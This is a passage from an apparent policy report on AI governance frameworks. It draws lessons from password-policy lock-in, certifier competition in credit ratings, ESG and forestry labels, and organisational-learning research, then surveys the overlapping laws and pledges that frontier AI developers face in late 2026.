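Many governments and companies based their password policies on NIST's guideline. NIST didn't reverse the advice until June 2017, in a new edition by Newton, Perlner and colleagues (2017). Burr, who co-wrote the new edition, told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had done. According to Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, the new text was largely similar to British government guidance from 2015. This doesn't prove that NIST learned from the British, but because a second publisher had already issued the better rule, organisations that followed it could benefit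 two years earlier.

The 2017 edition said that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes. The current edition, NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, replaced it in 2025 and uses stronger wording. It says organisations "shall not" require periodic changes or mixtures of character types, though they must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen a password.

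Other publishers moved at different speeds. Microsoft dropped password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. The payment card standard kept its 90-day rule until its 2022 edition, which only added an alternative. Where a password is a user's only protection, the organisation must now either change it every 90 days or continuously analyse the security of the account. The security standards for the North American electricity grid continued to require changes at least every 15 months. No systematic survey of frameworks seems to exist, and these examples can't establish an average delay. But some organisations had to follow the old rule for at least five years after NIST abandoned it.

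Habit also preserved password expiry. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on NIST's draft, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry. This is one person's experience, but he was writing seven years after NIST reversed the recommendation.

Arthur's model explains only part of this. Companies gain very little from having the same password rule as each other. They kept the old rule because auditors would check for it, or because it was already set in their software and nobody had a reason to change it. The rule was hard to replace because there were many copies of it, each with a different owner.

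The reversal also meant that organisations could no longer satisfy several frameworks by following the strictest, as states could with limits on failed logins, because one publisher now forbade what another required. An organisation subject to both NIST's current text and a simple 90-day rule for the same accounts couldn't comply with both without an exemption or an alternative like the one in the card standard.

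### What could lock in an AI framework

AI risk frameworks should be easier to replace than keyboard layouts. The layouts in Arthur's and David's accounts are fixed, so a user who wants something better has to switch to another layout. But a publisher can revise a framework, and its users can move to the new edition together. OWASP did this with its 2026 list of risks, and frontier developers can amend their own safety frameworks whenever they like. Anyone can also read most frameworks for free and borrow the good parts.

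A company can also follow two frameworks at once, whereas an office worker can't sensibly type on two keyboard layouts. Following both takes extra staff time, but it lets the company try a new framework before giving up the old one. So if anybody gets locked into an AI framework, the cause will probably be the people, contracts and laws that have come to depend on it, rather than its text.

Auditors are the closest equivalent to typists. Certification companies train staff to check the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and clients arrange their records to suit those staff. A rival standard couldn't attract clients until it had auditors, and certification companies would have little reason to train auditors until it had clients. This obstacle is fairly small for now because the accreditation system is still new. It should grow as more auditors qualify, so if the standard has serious faults, they will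 be easier to correct now than in ten years. The faults that matter most here are those a revision can't easily fix, such as certificates covering procedures and not models.

Procurement clauses can keep a standard in use even if nobody likes it. If a bank's contracts require suppliers to hold a particular certificate, a supplier with a better one still fails the requirement. The bank's purchasing staff could accept alternatives, but they would first have to learn what each one covers, and they get no reward for that. But a large buyer can start a switch by announcing that it will accept a new certificate from a certain date, because suppliers then know that others will switch too.

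Fixed numbers in law also cause lock-in, even without network effects. Several laws identify the most capable models partly by how much computation was used to train them. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of capability every year, then after three years developers could train an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computation, which could put it well below the threshold. Legislators may know this and still not find time to amend the figure. Letting a regulator update the number avoids some of the delay, but the regulator then has to defend each change to the companies it affects.

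The effect of citing a framework in law depends heavily on the wording. If a law names the 2023 edition of a document, companies must keep using that edition even after the publisher improves it. A Texas AI law passed in 2025 avoids this by giving companies a defence if they substantially comply with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI. It also accepts other recognised frameworks, which makes it easier for a better one to compete.

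However, referring to the latest version is also risky, because it gives future editions legal weight before anyone has seen them. NIST's current revision of the AI RMF, for example, follows a White House instruction, not a test or incident. If a publisher makes a framework worse, the change affects every company that relies on the law. Texas would have avoided being stuck with an old text by depending on NIST's judgement, though it also accepts other frameworks, so companies need not rely on NIST's.

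### Shared ideas are harder to replace than documents

A company can be free to switch frameworks and still be stuck with a bad idea if every alternative contains it. The frameworks that the OECD compared share one basic process, so a company that moves between them will keep any flaw in that process. The same would be true of a popular control, such as a pre-release test that misses how a model behaves over long use.

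Crosswalks help much less with this kind of lock-in, because they only match requirements that are already similar. A new framework built on a different idea would have mostly blank rows in the table, and companies might conclude that it was incomplete or expensive to adopt. Its developers would then have a reason to rewrite their requirements in the familiar form.

A larger number of frameworks can also slow the removal of a bad rule. Suppose ten frameworks contain the same rule, and each publisher revises its framework every five years, on independent, random schedules. If researchers find a fault in the rule and every publisher removes the rule at its next revision, it will stay in any one framework for an average of two and a half years. It will take an average of about four and a half years to disappear from all ten, and a company that must satisfy them all has to follow it until then.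 Real publishers would often be slower, since some would miss the research or disagree with it.

A single framework would not necessarily have been better for passwords. If NIST's had been the only one, there would have been no British guidance in 2015, and everyone would have had to wait for NIST's revision in 2017. A second framework helped when its authors reconsidered the problem, but the frameworks that had merely copied the 90-day rule then kept it in use.

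## Does competition between frameworks lower or raise their quality?

NIST and the British government didn't charge for their password advice, so they lost no money if a company found it too strict. Certification companies can lose money by being strict, because the organisations they judge pay them and can go elsewhere. Choosing the certifier, standards body or jurisdiction most likely to approve is called forum shopping, and it gives certifiers a reason to require less. But competition can also raise requirements, if critics compare rivals in public and the weaker one copies the stricter one's terms. Other markets for certificates and ratings provide evidence of both effects.

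### Why sponsors don't always want the easiest certifier

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, modelled the choice of certifier as a game in three steps. A sponsor, meaning anyone who wants others to adopt a product or standard, picks a certifier. The certifier examines it and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers care more about the sponsor's interests than others, and users know which. Certifiers that care less approve less often, but their approval persuades more people.

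Suppose buyers know that a product has a drawback worth −2 points to them, while its hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10. Without a certificate, they expect a loss of 2 points and don't buy. A certifier that cared only about buyers would approve the product if its hidden quality were above +2, which has a 40% chance. The product's sponsor would do better with a certifier that approves anything above −6, which has an 80% chance. Hidden quality among the products that pass then averages +2, which cancels the drawback, so buyers are still willing to buy. The sponsor picks this certifier because it is the most lenient one that can still persuade buyers. If it were any more lenient, they would expect a loss and ignore the certificate.

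A product with a larger known drawback needs a stricter certifier. If the drawback is −6, buyers need hidden quality to average +6 among approved products, so the certifier has to reject everything below +2, and the chance of approval falls to 40%. If the sponsor also offered buyers a concession worth 2 points, such as a cheaper licence, it could use a certifier with a cut-off of −2, and the chance would rise to 60%. The concession is worthwhile if it costs the sponsor less than a third of its profit. The sponsor doesn't need a certifier if buyers already want the product.

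In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (2005), Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested an earlier version of the model on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They gave each body up to four points for friendliness to sponsors, such as one point if all its members were companies, and up to two points for the concessions it required, such as licensing patents for free. Friendlier bodies tended to require fewer concessions (a correlation of −0.53). Mature technologies also tended to go to friendlier bodies, which fits the model if users find mature technologies more attractive. The scores are rough, though, and a rule about patents is easier for users to understand than a safety audit.

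In this model, forum shopping doesn't fool anyone, and Lerner and Tirole found cases where regulating the choice of certifier would do harm. But if users can't tell which certifiers are lenient, a lenient certifier's approval is worth as much as a strict one's, and every sponsor will want the lenient certifier. The basic model also includes only the sponsor and the users, so a certificate could satisfy both and still be too lenient for people who never bought the product but could be hurt by it.

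### When an industry writes its own label

Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, modeled competition between an environmental group that sets its standard to maximize total improvement and an industry association that sets its standard to maximize total profit. Improving costs some companies more than others. Shoppers understand both labels perfectly and pay more for greener goods.

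The table shows their results for a simple case in which companies' costs are spread evenly. The last column multiplies each standard by the share of companies that meet it.

| Labels available | Group's standard | Companies meeting it | Industry's standard | Companies meeting it | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's only | 9.0 | 15.6% | None | None | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | None | None | 2.2 | 43.2% | 0.93 |
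| Both | 9.0 | 8.4% | 1.5 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

When both labels are available, the environmental group loses nearly half its companies to the industry label, and the industry label is weaker than it would be without a rival. The industry no longer needs to serve the companies that can improve cheaply, because they can use the strict label, so it loosens its own to attract the rest. In this case, the gain from newly certified companies exactly offsets the loss from those that moved to the easier label.

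When costs are distributed differently across companies, competition can raise or lower the total. In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, competition helped when a few specialists could improve cheaply and most companies couldn't, because the second label brought in companies that would otherwise have done nothing. It did harm when most companies had similar costs, because the two labels were competing for the same members. Fischer and Lyon suggest that several labels may be useful while an industry is young and that merging them may be better later. They note that there was too little data on real labels to test the simulations.

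### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A company that issues bonds usually pays the agencies that rate them, although investors rely on the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. A third agency, Fitch, then grew quickly, partly through mergers. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in an industry group that included airlines and trucking.

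Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to see how the two older agencies behaved when they faced a stronger rival. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, their ratings moved closer to the top grade and became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also got worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe enough for cautious investors. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. (Those figures come from one version of the analysis.)

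Becker and Milbourn think reputation explains this result. An agency that expects large profits for years has a lot to lose from a record of bad ratings. Competition reduces those future profits, so the agency has less reason to rate carefully. Careless ratings can also take years to hurt an agency, since many bonds are first rated ten or even 20 years before they fall due. Forum shopping doesn't explain the result, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid.

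Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some way that also affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked several versions of this objection and rejected them. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. Studies of other kinds of rating found that competition helped. Becker and Milbourn cite research on insurance companies, whose ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with the one existing agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, found that competition weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. A second agency may do more good than a third, but this evidence is too mixed to show that competition between raters generally lowers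 quality.

### Raters whom investors pay

One remedy for flattering ratings is to charge the people who use them. Investors already pay for ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

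Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find the source of the disagreement. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement. For example, one rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. Another 38% arose because raters covered different subjects, and only 6% because they gave the subjects different weights. Raters' general opinions of a company also seem to have influenced the scores they gave it in individual categories, since a rater that scored a company highly in one category was more likely to do so in the others.

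When investors pay, a rater has less reason to flatter the companies it rates, but its measurements can still be poor. Berg and colleagues warn that companies get mixed signals about which improvements count and may therefore make fewer of them. The study can't show whether competition caused this, because it doesn't compare the six raters with a market that had only one. A single compulsory rating would bring back the problem of lock-in. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because doing so would fix an imperfect measure in place and discourage research on better ones.

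### Rival labels for forests and coffee

The best case for competition comes from forestry. In 1993 a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests. A year later the American timber industry set up its own program, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. Environmental groups attacked the SFI for years, and in 2005 they called it greenwashing in a full-page New York Times advertisement.

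The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that this kind of public comparison had improved the industry's programme. Critics compared the two labels' rules, and SFI's backers had to respond to each gap that buyers might notice. For example, SFI began with companies reporting on themselves and later introduced outside audits. Her evidence is a case history, so we can't tell from it how SFI would have developed without a rival.

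*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared the American rules of the FSC and SFI forestry labels between 2008 and 2016 on 48 issues, such as workers' rights and limits on clearcutting. The labels covered much the same issues throughout, and both added specific, compulsory requirements. FSC added more, so the gap between them widened even as both became stricter. FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them.

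This helps to explain why researchers had disagreed about whether the labels were converging. The two programmes covered similar topics, but the industry label was well behind on binding requirements. The finding also supports part of Overdevest's argument, because the weaker label did get stricter. But the study covers only the written rules, not how carefully auditors applied them, and it doesn't always show whether one label was reacting to the other. For instance, both started to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and something else may have prompted both.

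Coffee has even more labels, including Fairtrade, organic and Rainforest Alliance. *The Emergence of a Standards Market* (Reinecke, Manning and Von Hagen, 2012) found that these schemes had converged on shared "rules of the game" while keeping different requirements for farmers. The ISEAL Alliance, an association of sustainability schemes, publishes shared rules like these, for example on whom to consult when writing a standard. Agreement on procedure can raise the quality of the weakest schemes while letting each experiment with its own requirements. It can also make a lenient scheme look as serious as a strict one, because both can cite the same careful process. Reinecke and colleagues studied how the schemes developed, not whether farms improved.

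### What decides the direction

Critics in the forestry dispute could read both labels' rules, but hardly anyone could see how closely an auditor had inspected a particular forest. This difference probably matters a great deal, because outsiders can embarrass a publisher whose written rules are weaker than a competitor's, but they can't tell a lenient auditor's certificate from a strict one's when auditors compete to apply the same rules.

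Buyers can sometimes roughly judge how strict a label is by whether its sponsor is an industry association, a government or an independent body, according to a study of 352 environmental labels described in LSE Business Review (2018). Knowing the sponsor doesn't help them compare two auditors who work under the same label. Expert buyers can notice more. Governments with their own Common Criteria certification bodies, for example, noticed uneven certificates that an ordinary purchasing department would probably have missed.

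Payment matters most when nobody checks the auditor's work. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

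A binding minimum standard can limit the damage from competition where buyers can't judge quality. It might come from a law, an accreditation body that withdraws approval from careless certifiers, or a label's owner that expels them. But a minimum standard gives certifiers no reason to exceed it. If customers treat all certificates alike, most certifiers will probably settle close to the minimum, so quality depends largely on how high it is and whether anybody enforces it.

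### Certificates and auditors for AI

No study seems to compare how strictly certifiers apply ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, so any forecast has to rest on these other markets. A company chooses and pays its certifier, so certifiers can compete on price, speed and how much evidence they ask for. They can't compete by writing weaker requirements, because they all work from the same text. A customer who sees the certificate learns little about the certifier's price, speed or demands for evidence. Accreditation of certifiers should ensure a minimum standard, though that system is still new.

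This market looks more like the one for auditors in Gujarat than the one for forest labels, which is a reason to expect lenient audits. Leniency is less likely if customers ask to see the audit report, or if accreditation bodies regularly repeat some of the certifiers' work. It is more likely if customers want the certificate only because a contract requires one, since neither the buyer nor the seller then has much interest in a strict audit.

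Lerner and Tirole's model also suggests that frontier developers can use lenient auditors, because sponsors of attractive products can use lenient certifiers and frontier models strongly attract customers for reasons that have little to do with safety. A little-known start-up might need a demanding auditor to win its first hospital contract, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users can sell its product without one, even though its models could do far more harm. This is an inference, since economists designed the model for other markets, but it suggests that customers alone won't create demand for the strictest audits where they matter most.

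Frontier developers will soon be choosing more auditors, because six American companies have agreed to hire outside ones by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Nobody yet knows how independent these auditors will be, but the market has some worrying features. With so few clients, an auditor that works for three of them would lose a third of that business by offending one. Auditors will also get little feedback on their accuracy. A credit rating agency eventually learns which companies defaulted, but an auditor that wrongly approves a developer's safeguards against biological weapons may never find out if nobody attempts an attack. An auditor can hardly build a reputation for accuracy when so few of its judgements are tested.

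Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, so a good auditor can find other work after losing a client, and a developer can't easily switch to a more lenient auditor. New audit firms would reduce the shortage and make such switching easier.

Competition between the developers' own safety frameworks is more like competition in forestry, since the texts are public and critics can compare them. But developers can copy weaker provisions as well as stronger ones, and some have written clauses that let them relax safeguards when a rival does. Fischer and Lyon's results also suggest that a lenient standard could be useful for the thousands of ordinary businesses that would otherwise do nothing about AI risk, but that among a handful of frontier developers with similar skills and budgets, it would mostly give companies that could meet a strict standard an easier alternative.

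Regulators could copy parts of the Gujarat experiment by assigning auditors to developers, paying the auditors from a common fund, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. A smaller step would be to make developers disclose every auditor they hire or dismiss. Otherwise a developer could drop an auditor after seeing a critical draft, hire another, and publish only the second opinion. Auditors are unlikely to volunteer this information. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain in *Fear of Rejection?* that certifiers often conceal the names of applicants they turn down because applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection and because secrecy can increase a certifier's market power.

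## Under what conditions does variety produce learning?

A certifier that conceals its rejections also keeps other applicants from learning what went wrong. An industry can learn from rival frameworks only if people can see how well each one works and act on it. Researchers have studied when this happens in organisations, small groups and governments.

### Exploring and exploiting

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, which means trying new practices, from exploitation, which means refining and using practices that already work. A security team explores when it tries an unfamiliar way of spotting intruders, and exploits when it gets faster at installing updates. A team that only explores gets little use out of its experiments, while one that only exploits may become very good at an inferior method. Organisations tend to assign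 more staff to exploitation because its rewards come sooner and are more certain.

March built a small computer model of the problem. The world consists of 30 statements, each true or false. Fifty members of an organisation start with random beliefs about them, and the organisation has a shared code of beliefs, which starts blank. In each round, members replace some of their beliefs with the code's. The organisation then revises the code towards the majority view of the members who get more statements right than the code does. Eventually everybody agrees with the code and learning stops, even if the code is wrong.

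The code ended up most accurate when the organisation revised it quickly but members adopted it slowly, because members who conform at once can no longer correct it. If the code stands for a shared framework and the members for companies that use it, it is best if the publisher revises the framework often and the companies don't all rush to comply. Regulators usually want prompt compliance, often with a text that seldom changes.

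The slow learners contributed most of the useful differences, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, and March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer to learn slowly. A company that spends money on an unproven safeguard may likewise end up mostly helping its competitors.

March also simulated a changing world, in which each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each round. With the same 50 members throughout, the code improved at first, then decayed until it was no better than guessing. Replacing about a tenth of the members with newcomers each round prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they didn't all believe the same things. Attackers' methods change too, so an industry that has agreed on the right controls still needs some people who do things differently.

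### The best of several designs

Trying several frameworks can help an industry if it can tell which one is best. Suppose the quality of frameworks follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the mean. A single framework has an expected quality of 0, but the expected quality of the best of several rises with the number tried.

| Designs tried | Expected best, if independent | Expected best, if correlated at 0.75 |
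|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |

A framework at 1.54 is better than about 94% of the designs people might have written. The first few alternatives add the most. Going from one design to three adds 0.85, while going from five to ten adds 0.38.

The right-hand column shows the gains if the designs descend from a common source. Each design's quality then has an inherited part that all of them share and a part of its own. A correlation of 0.75 means that the inherited part accounts for 75% of the variance. Choosing among the designs can't improve that part, so any gain comes from the other 25%. Its standard deviation is √0.25, or 0.5, which halves every gain. Ten related designs therefore yield a smaller gain than three independent ones, and a hundred would yield slightly less than six.

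This calculation is an illustration, since nobody has measured the quality of frameworks on such a scale or how closely they are related. It also assumes that people can recognise the best design. If they choose by a test that correlates only 0.5 with true quality, the design they pick from ten independent ones is again worth only 0.77 on average. If the test doesn't correlate with quality at all, having more designs to choose from doesn't help.

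Variety also makes the worst design worse. The worst of ten independent designs has an expected quality of −1.54, and some company will be using it. March pointed out that variability helps an organisation that wants to come first but hurts one that wants to avoid coming last, and in safety the worst performer often matters most.

Suppose a design fails dangerously if its quality is below −1, which has a 16% chance. If ten companies all use the same design, there is a 16% chance that all ten fail together. If each has its own independent design, the chance that at least one fails is 82%, but it is almost impossible for all ten to fail. Variety is therefore a bad choice where a single failure would be a catastrophe, unless companies can find the bad designs before relying on them. It is a much better choice where society could cope with one failure but not ten at once.

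### How fast should good ideas spread?

Most companies benefit from the best design only if they copy it, but copying reduces variety. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a computer simulation in which agents searched for solutions to a hard problem and copied others who were doing better. When every agent could see all the others, the group soon settled on a decent solution and stopped finding better ones. Groups in which each agent saw only a few neighbours did better in the long run.

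Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result with people. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), they reported 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 worked on a complex problem. The groups in which information spread quickly did better, even though researchers had expected that kind of problem to favour slow spreading. But in a later experiment, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, the result was consistent with the simulation, and the groups with slower information sharing won every trial of a data science competition.

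*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) suggests that the answer depends on how people choose what to copy. It simulated groups of 100 agents, each of which looked at a few others before deciding what to do. When agents copied the best performer they saw, networks that spread information slowly did better, because in fast networks everyone settled on the same mediocre solution. When agents copied the most common solution they saw, fast networks did better. The people in Mason and Watts's experiment seem to have favoured solutions that two or three of their neighbours shared, which would explain the experiment's result.

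The agents in Barkoczi and Galesic's model adopted a solution, even the most common one, only if it scored higher than the one they already had. Companies that copied the 90-day password rule had no such score to check. The model therefore doesn't show that fast spreading is harmless when companies pick a framework because everyone else uses it.

Timing may also matter. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups whose members only copied better performers often did worse than people working alone. Groups that first worked together on new solutions and copied afterwards did well on both their best solution and their average. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (2023) found that teams with more interaction were better at refining their work, while teams with less were better at innovating, though the effects were modest.

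These results give some support to letting frameworks develop separately for a while before merging them. But they come from puzzles and simulations where every solution has a definite score, while the owner of a security framework has to find a way to score it.

### When American states copied success

American states provide evidence from real policies. Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997 to cover children in low-income families. States could expand their existing Medicaid programme or set up a separate one, and they had some choice over which families qualified.

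In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied how states changed their programmes between 1998 and 2001. He compared pairs of states year by year to see whether one had moved towards the other's policy. States were more likely to copy those with successful policies, and he considered the evidence for this strong.

But evidence that a policy worked influenced the states more when the change cut a programme's costs than when it raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, adds that lawmakers may copy a policy because they think it will help them get re-elected. If companies behave similarly, news of a cheap control that works will spread further than news of an expensive one, and some companies will copy whatever impresses customers.

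### Four conditions, and cybersecurity's record

The health programme had several advantages that a collection of frameworks may lack. States' policies really differed, and officials could measure an outcome, such as how many children had insurance. States reported to the same federal government, which made comparison easier. And a state that liked another's policy could usually adopt it.

The same four conditions follow from the best-of-several calculation. Without real differences, the correlation between designs approaches 1 and the gain from choosing among them disappears. If nobody measures outcomes, or if organisations report them in ways that others can't compare, people can't tell which design is best. Without freedom to copy, only the organisations that started with the best design benefit from it. An industry that fails badly on any one condition will therefore learn little, however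 well it does on the other three.

Cybersecurity frameworks had some real differences, but fewer than the number of documents suggests. The four federal agencies' rules for the states, for example, differed mostly in settings such as how long to keep audit records. Comparing those rules could show which setting works best, but not whether the money would be better spent on another control. Comparing Cyber Essentials with ISO/IEC 27001 would teach more, because they differ in how an organisation chooses its controls.

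Measuring outcomes was much harder, partly because serious breaches are infrequent. Suppose 5% of organisations have a serious breach each year under one framework and 4% under another, so the better framework prevents a fifth of breaches. A study that randomly assigned organisations to the two frameworks would need to follow about 6,700 in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. No study of security frameworks described so far comes close to that design. Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials come closest to a large outcome measure, but nobody assigned the certificates at random.

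Cybersecurity also mostly lacked comparable reporting, which should have been easier to arrange. Regulators wanted different details about incidents, and the agencies that assessed the states' systems made little use of one another's findings. Once companies have to report under CIRCIA, it could eventually produce consistent incident figures across many industries.

Publishers were free to copy from each other's frameworks, and they did so constantly. The organisations that had to follow the frameworks had less freedom. A company convinced by the British password guidance still couldn't drop its 90-day expiry rule if a customer's contract required one.

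Ideas spread in cybersecurity, but people had little evidence about which ones were worth spreading. This is close to the worst case in the simulations, where groups copy early and stop looking for anything better. It's worse in one respect, because the simulated groups knew their scores.

### Common measurement, varied practice

Some of these conditions seem to conflict, because comparable results require some uniformity, while real differences and freedom to copy require some independence. The conflict mostly disappears once organisations standardise how they measure results but remain free to choose their own methods. For example, several hospitals could hire the same team to stage a break-in to their networks and record how long each took to notice it. One hospital might rely on software that flags unusual behaviour and another on staff who watch the network at night. The test couldn't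 compare these methods if every hospital had to use the same software, and hospitals that chose their own tests would probably pick ones they expected to pass.

Political scientists and lawyers call a system built on this principle experimentalist governance. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) describes it as a cycle. Central and local bodies agree on provisional goals and ways to measure progress. Local bodies may pursue the goals however they like, but in return they must report regularly on their results and submit to a peer review that compares them with others who used different methods. The participants then revise the goals, measures and procedures based on what they found. Sabel and Zeitlin think this suits problems where nobody knows the solution in advance and no single body is powerful enough to impose one.

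Differences between competing frameworks are not enough to make them an experimentalist system. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) argues that such a system needs a centre that pools information and organises reviews, and often a "penalty default", an outcome that everybody dislikes and that will follow if they refuse to cooperate. The penalty default gives organisations a reason to share results they would rather keep to themselves.

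Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which came into force in 1989. Countries report each year how much of the controlled chemicals they produce, import and export. Committees of experts examine whether substitutes are feasible for particular uses, such as refrigerants, solvents and fire extinguishers. Every four years the members reassess the controls using current evidence and can add or remove chemicals. Countries outside the treaty face restrictions on trade in the chemicals, and early on there were also threats of trade sanctions.

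The treaty has a good reputation, but a country can count tonnes of a chemical far more easily than a company can count attacks that didn't happen. De Burca and colleagues also say that they did not try to evaluate the successes and failures of experimentalist systems.

The European Union's Open Method of Coordination, through which member states coordinate policies on issues such as employment, is a less encouraging case. Members agree on common goals, write national programmes, report on progress and sometimes revise the goals, much as in Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle. *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (Borrás and Radaelli, 2010) reviewed the research and found a mixed record. Targets, prescriptions and attempts at monitoring from above had hindered experiments. The method also required a lot of administrative capacity, so even a system designed for learning can cause attention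 dilution.

Learning therefore depends partly on what the centre measures and how it uses the results. If it sets a target for how many staff receive security training, it is measuring a method, which discourages organisations from trying software that would make the training unnecessary. If it measures how long intruders go unnoticed, organisations can choose their own method. But if a regulator fines whoever has the worst figure, organisations will avoid risky experiments and may look less hard for intruders, since undetected intrusions aren't included in the figure. A regulator might get more honest results by penalising failure to report instead. It might also keep a separate minimum standard for safeguards that are too important to experiment with.

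Even a good measure can become less reliable with repeated use. If every hospital faces the same staged break-in each year, security staff will learn to recognise it, and their scores will improve faster than their security. For that reason, Sabel and Zeitlin include measures among the things to revise. Revising a test makes this year's results harder to compare with last year's. The hospitals could run both the old and new tests for a year, though they would then have to prepare for two.

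## How many overlapping rules do frontier AI developers now face?

More than a thousand documents deal with AI governance, but only about ten set requirements for companies because they train the most capable models. The table lists these and some proposals, as they stood in early December 2026, for a large American developer that also sells in Europe.

| Instrument | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
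| EU AI Act | Law | Applies to general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | Law | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Approved by June 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act | Open to signature since 2025 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary pledge | Dates from May 2024 |
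| Federal testing before release | Voluntary agreements | Under way |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
| Dumfries House Principles | Voluntary principles | No legal force |
| Michigan HB 4668 and Massachusetts S 2630 | Proposals | Under discussion in June 2026 |
| Australia's planned law | Proposal | Not yet law |

Congress is also considering several bills, and the Trump administration wants a federal law that would pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws.

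### The laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

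Such a company must publish a frontier safety framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

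The company still chooses most of what its framework contains, but it must then comply with the framework, and California can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a developer copies a voluntary promise from the White House accord into its published framework, California could enforce that promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with wording nearly identical to California's, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It repeals and replaces the earlier text, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It takes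 effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

California and New York now require almost the same safety framework. Gluck lists the remaining differences in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, name their main owners, renew the registration every two years and share the cost of running the programme. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones. California's law protects employees who report dangers, while New York's doesn't mention them.

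Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SB 315 requires outside evaluation, while the other two state laws, in California and New York, only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

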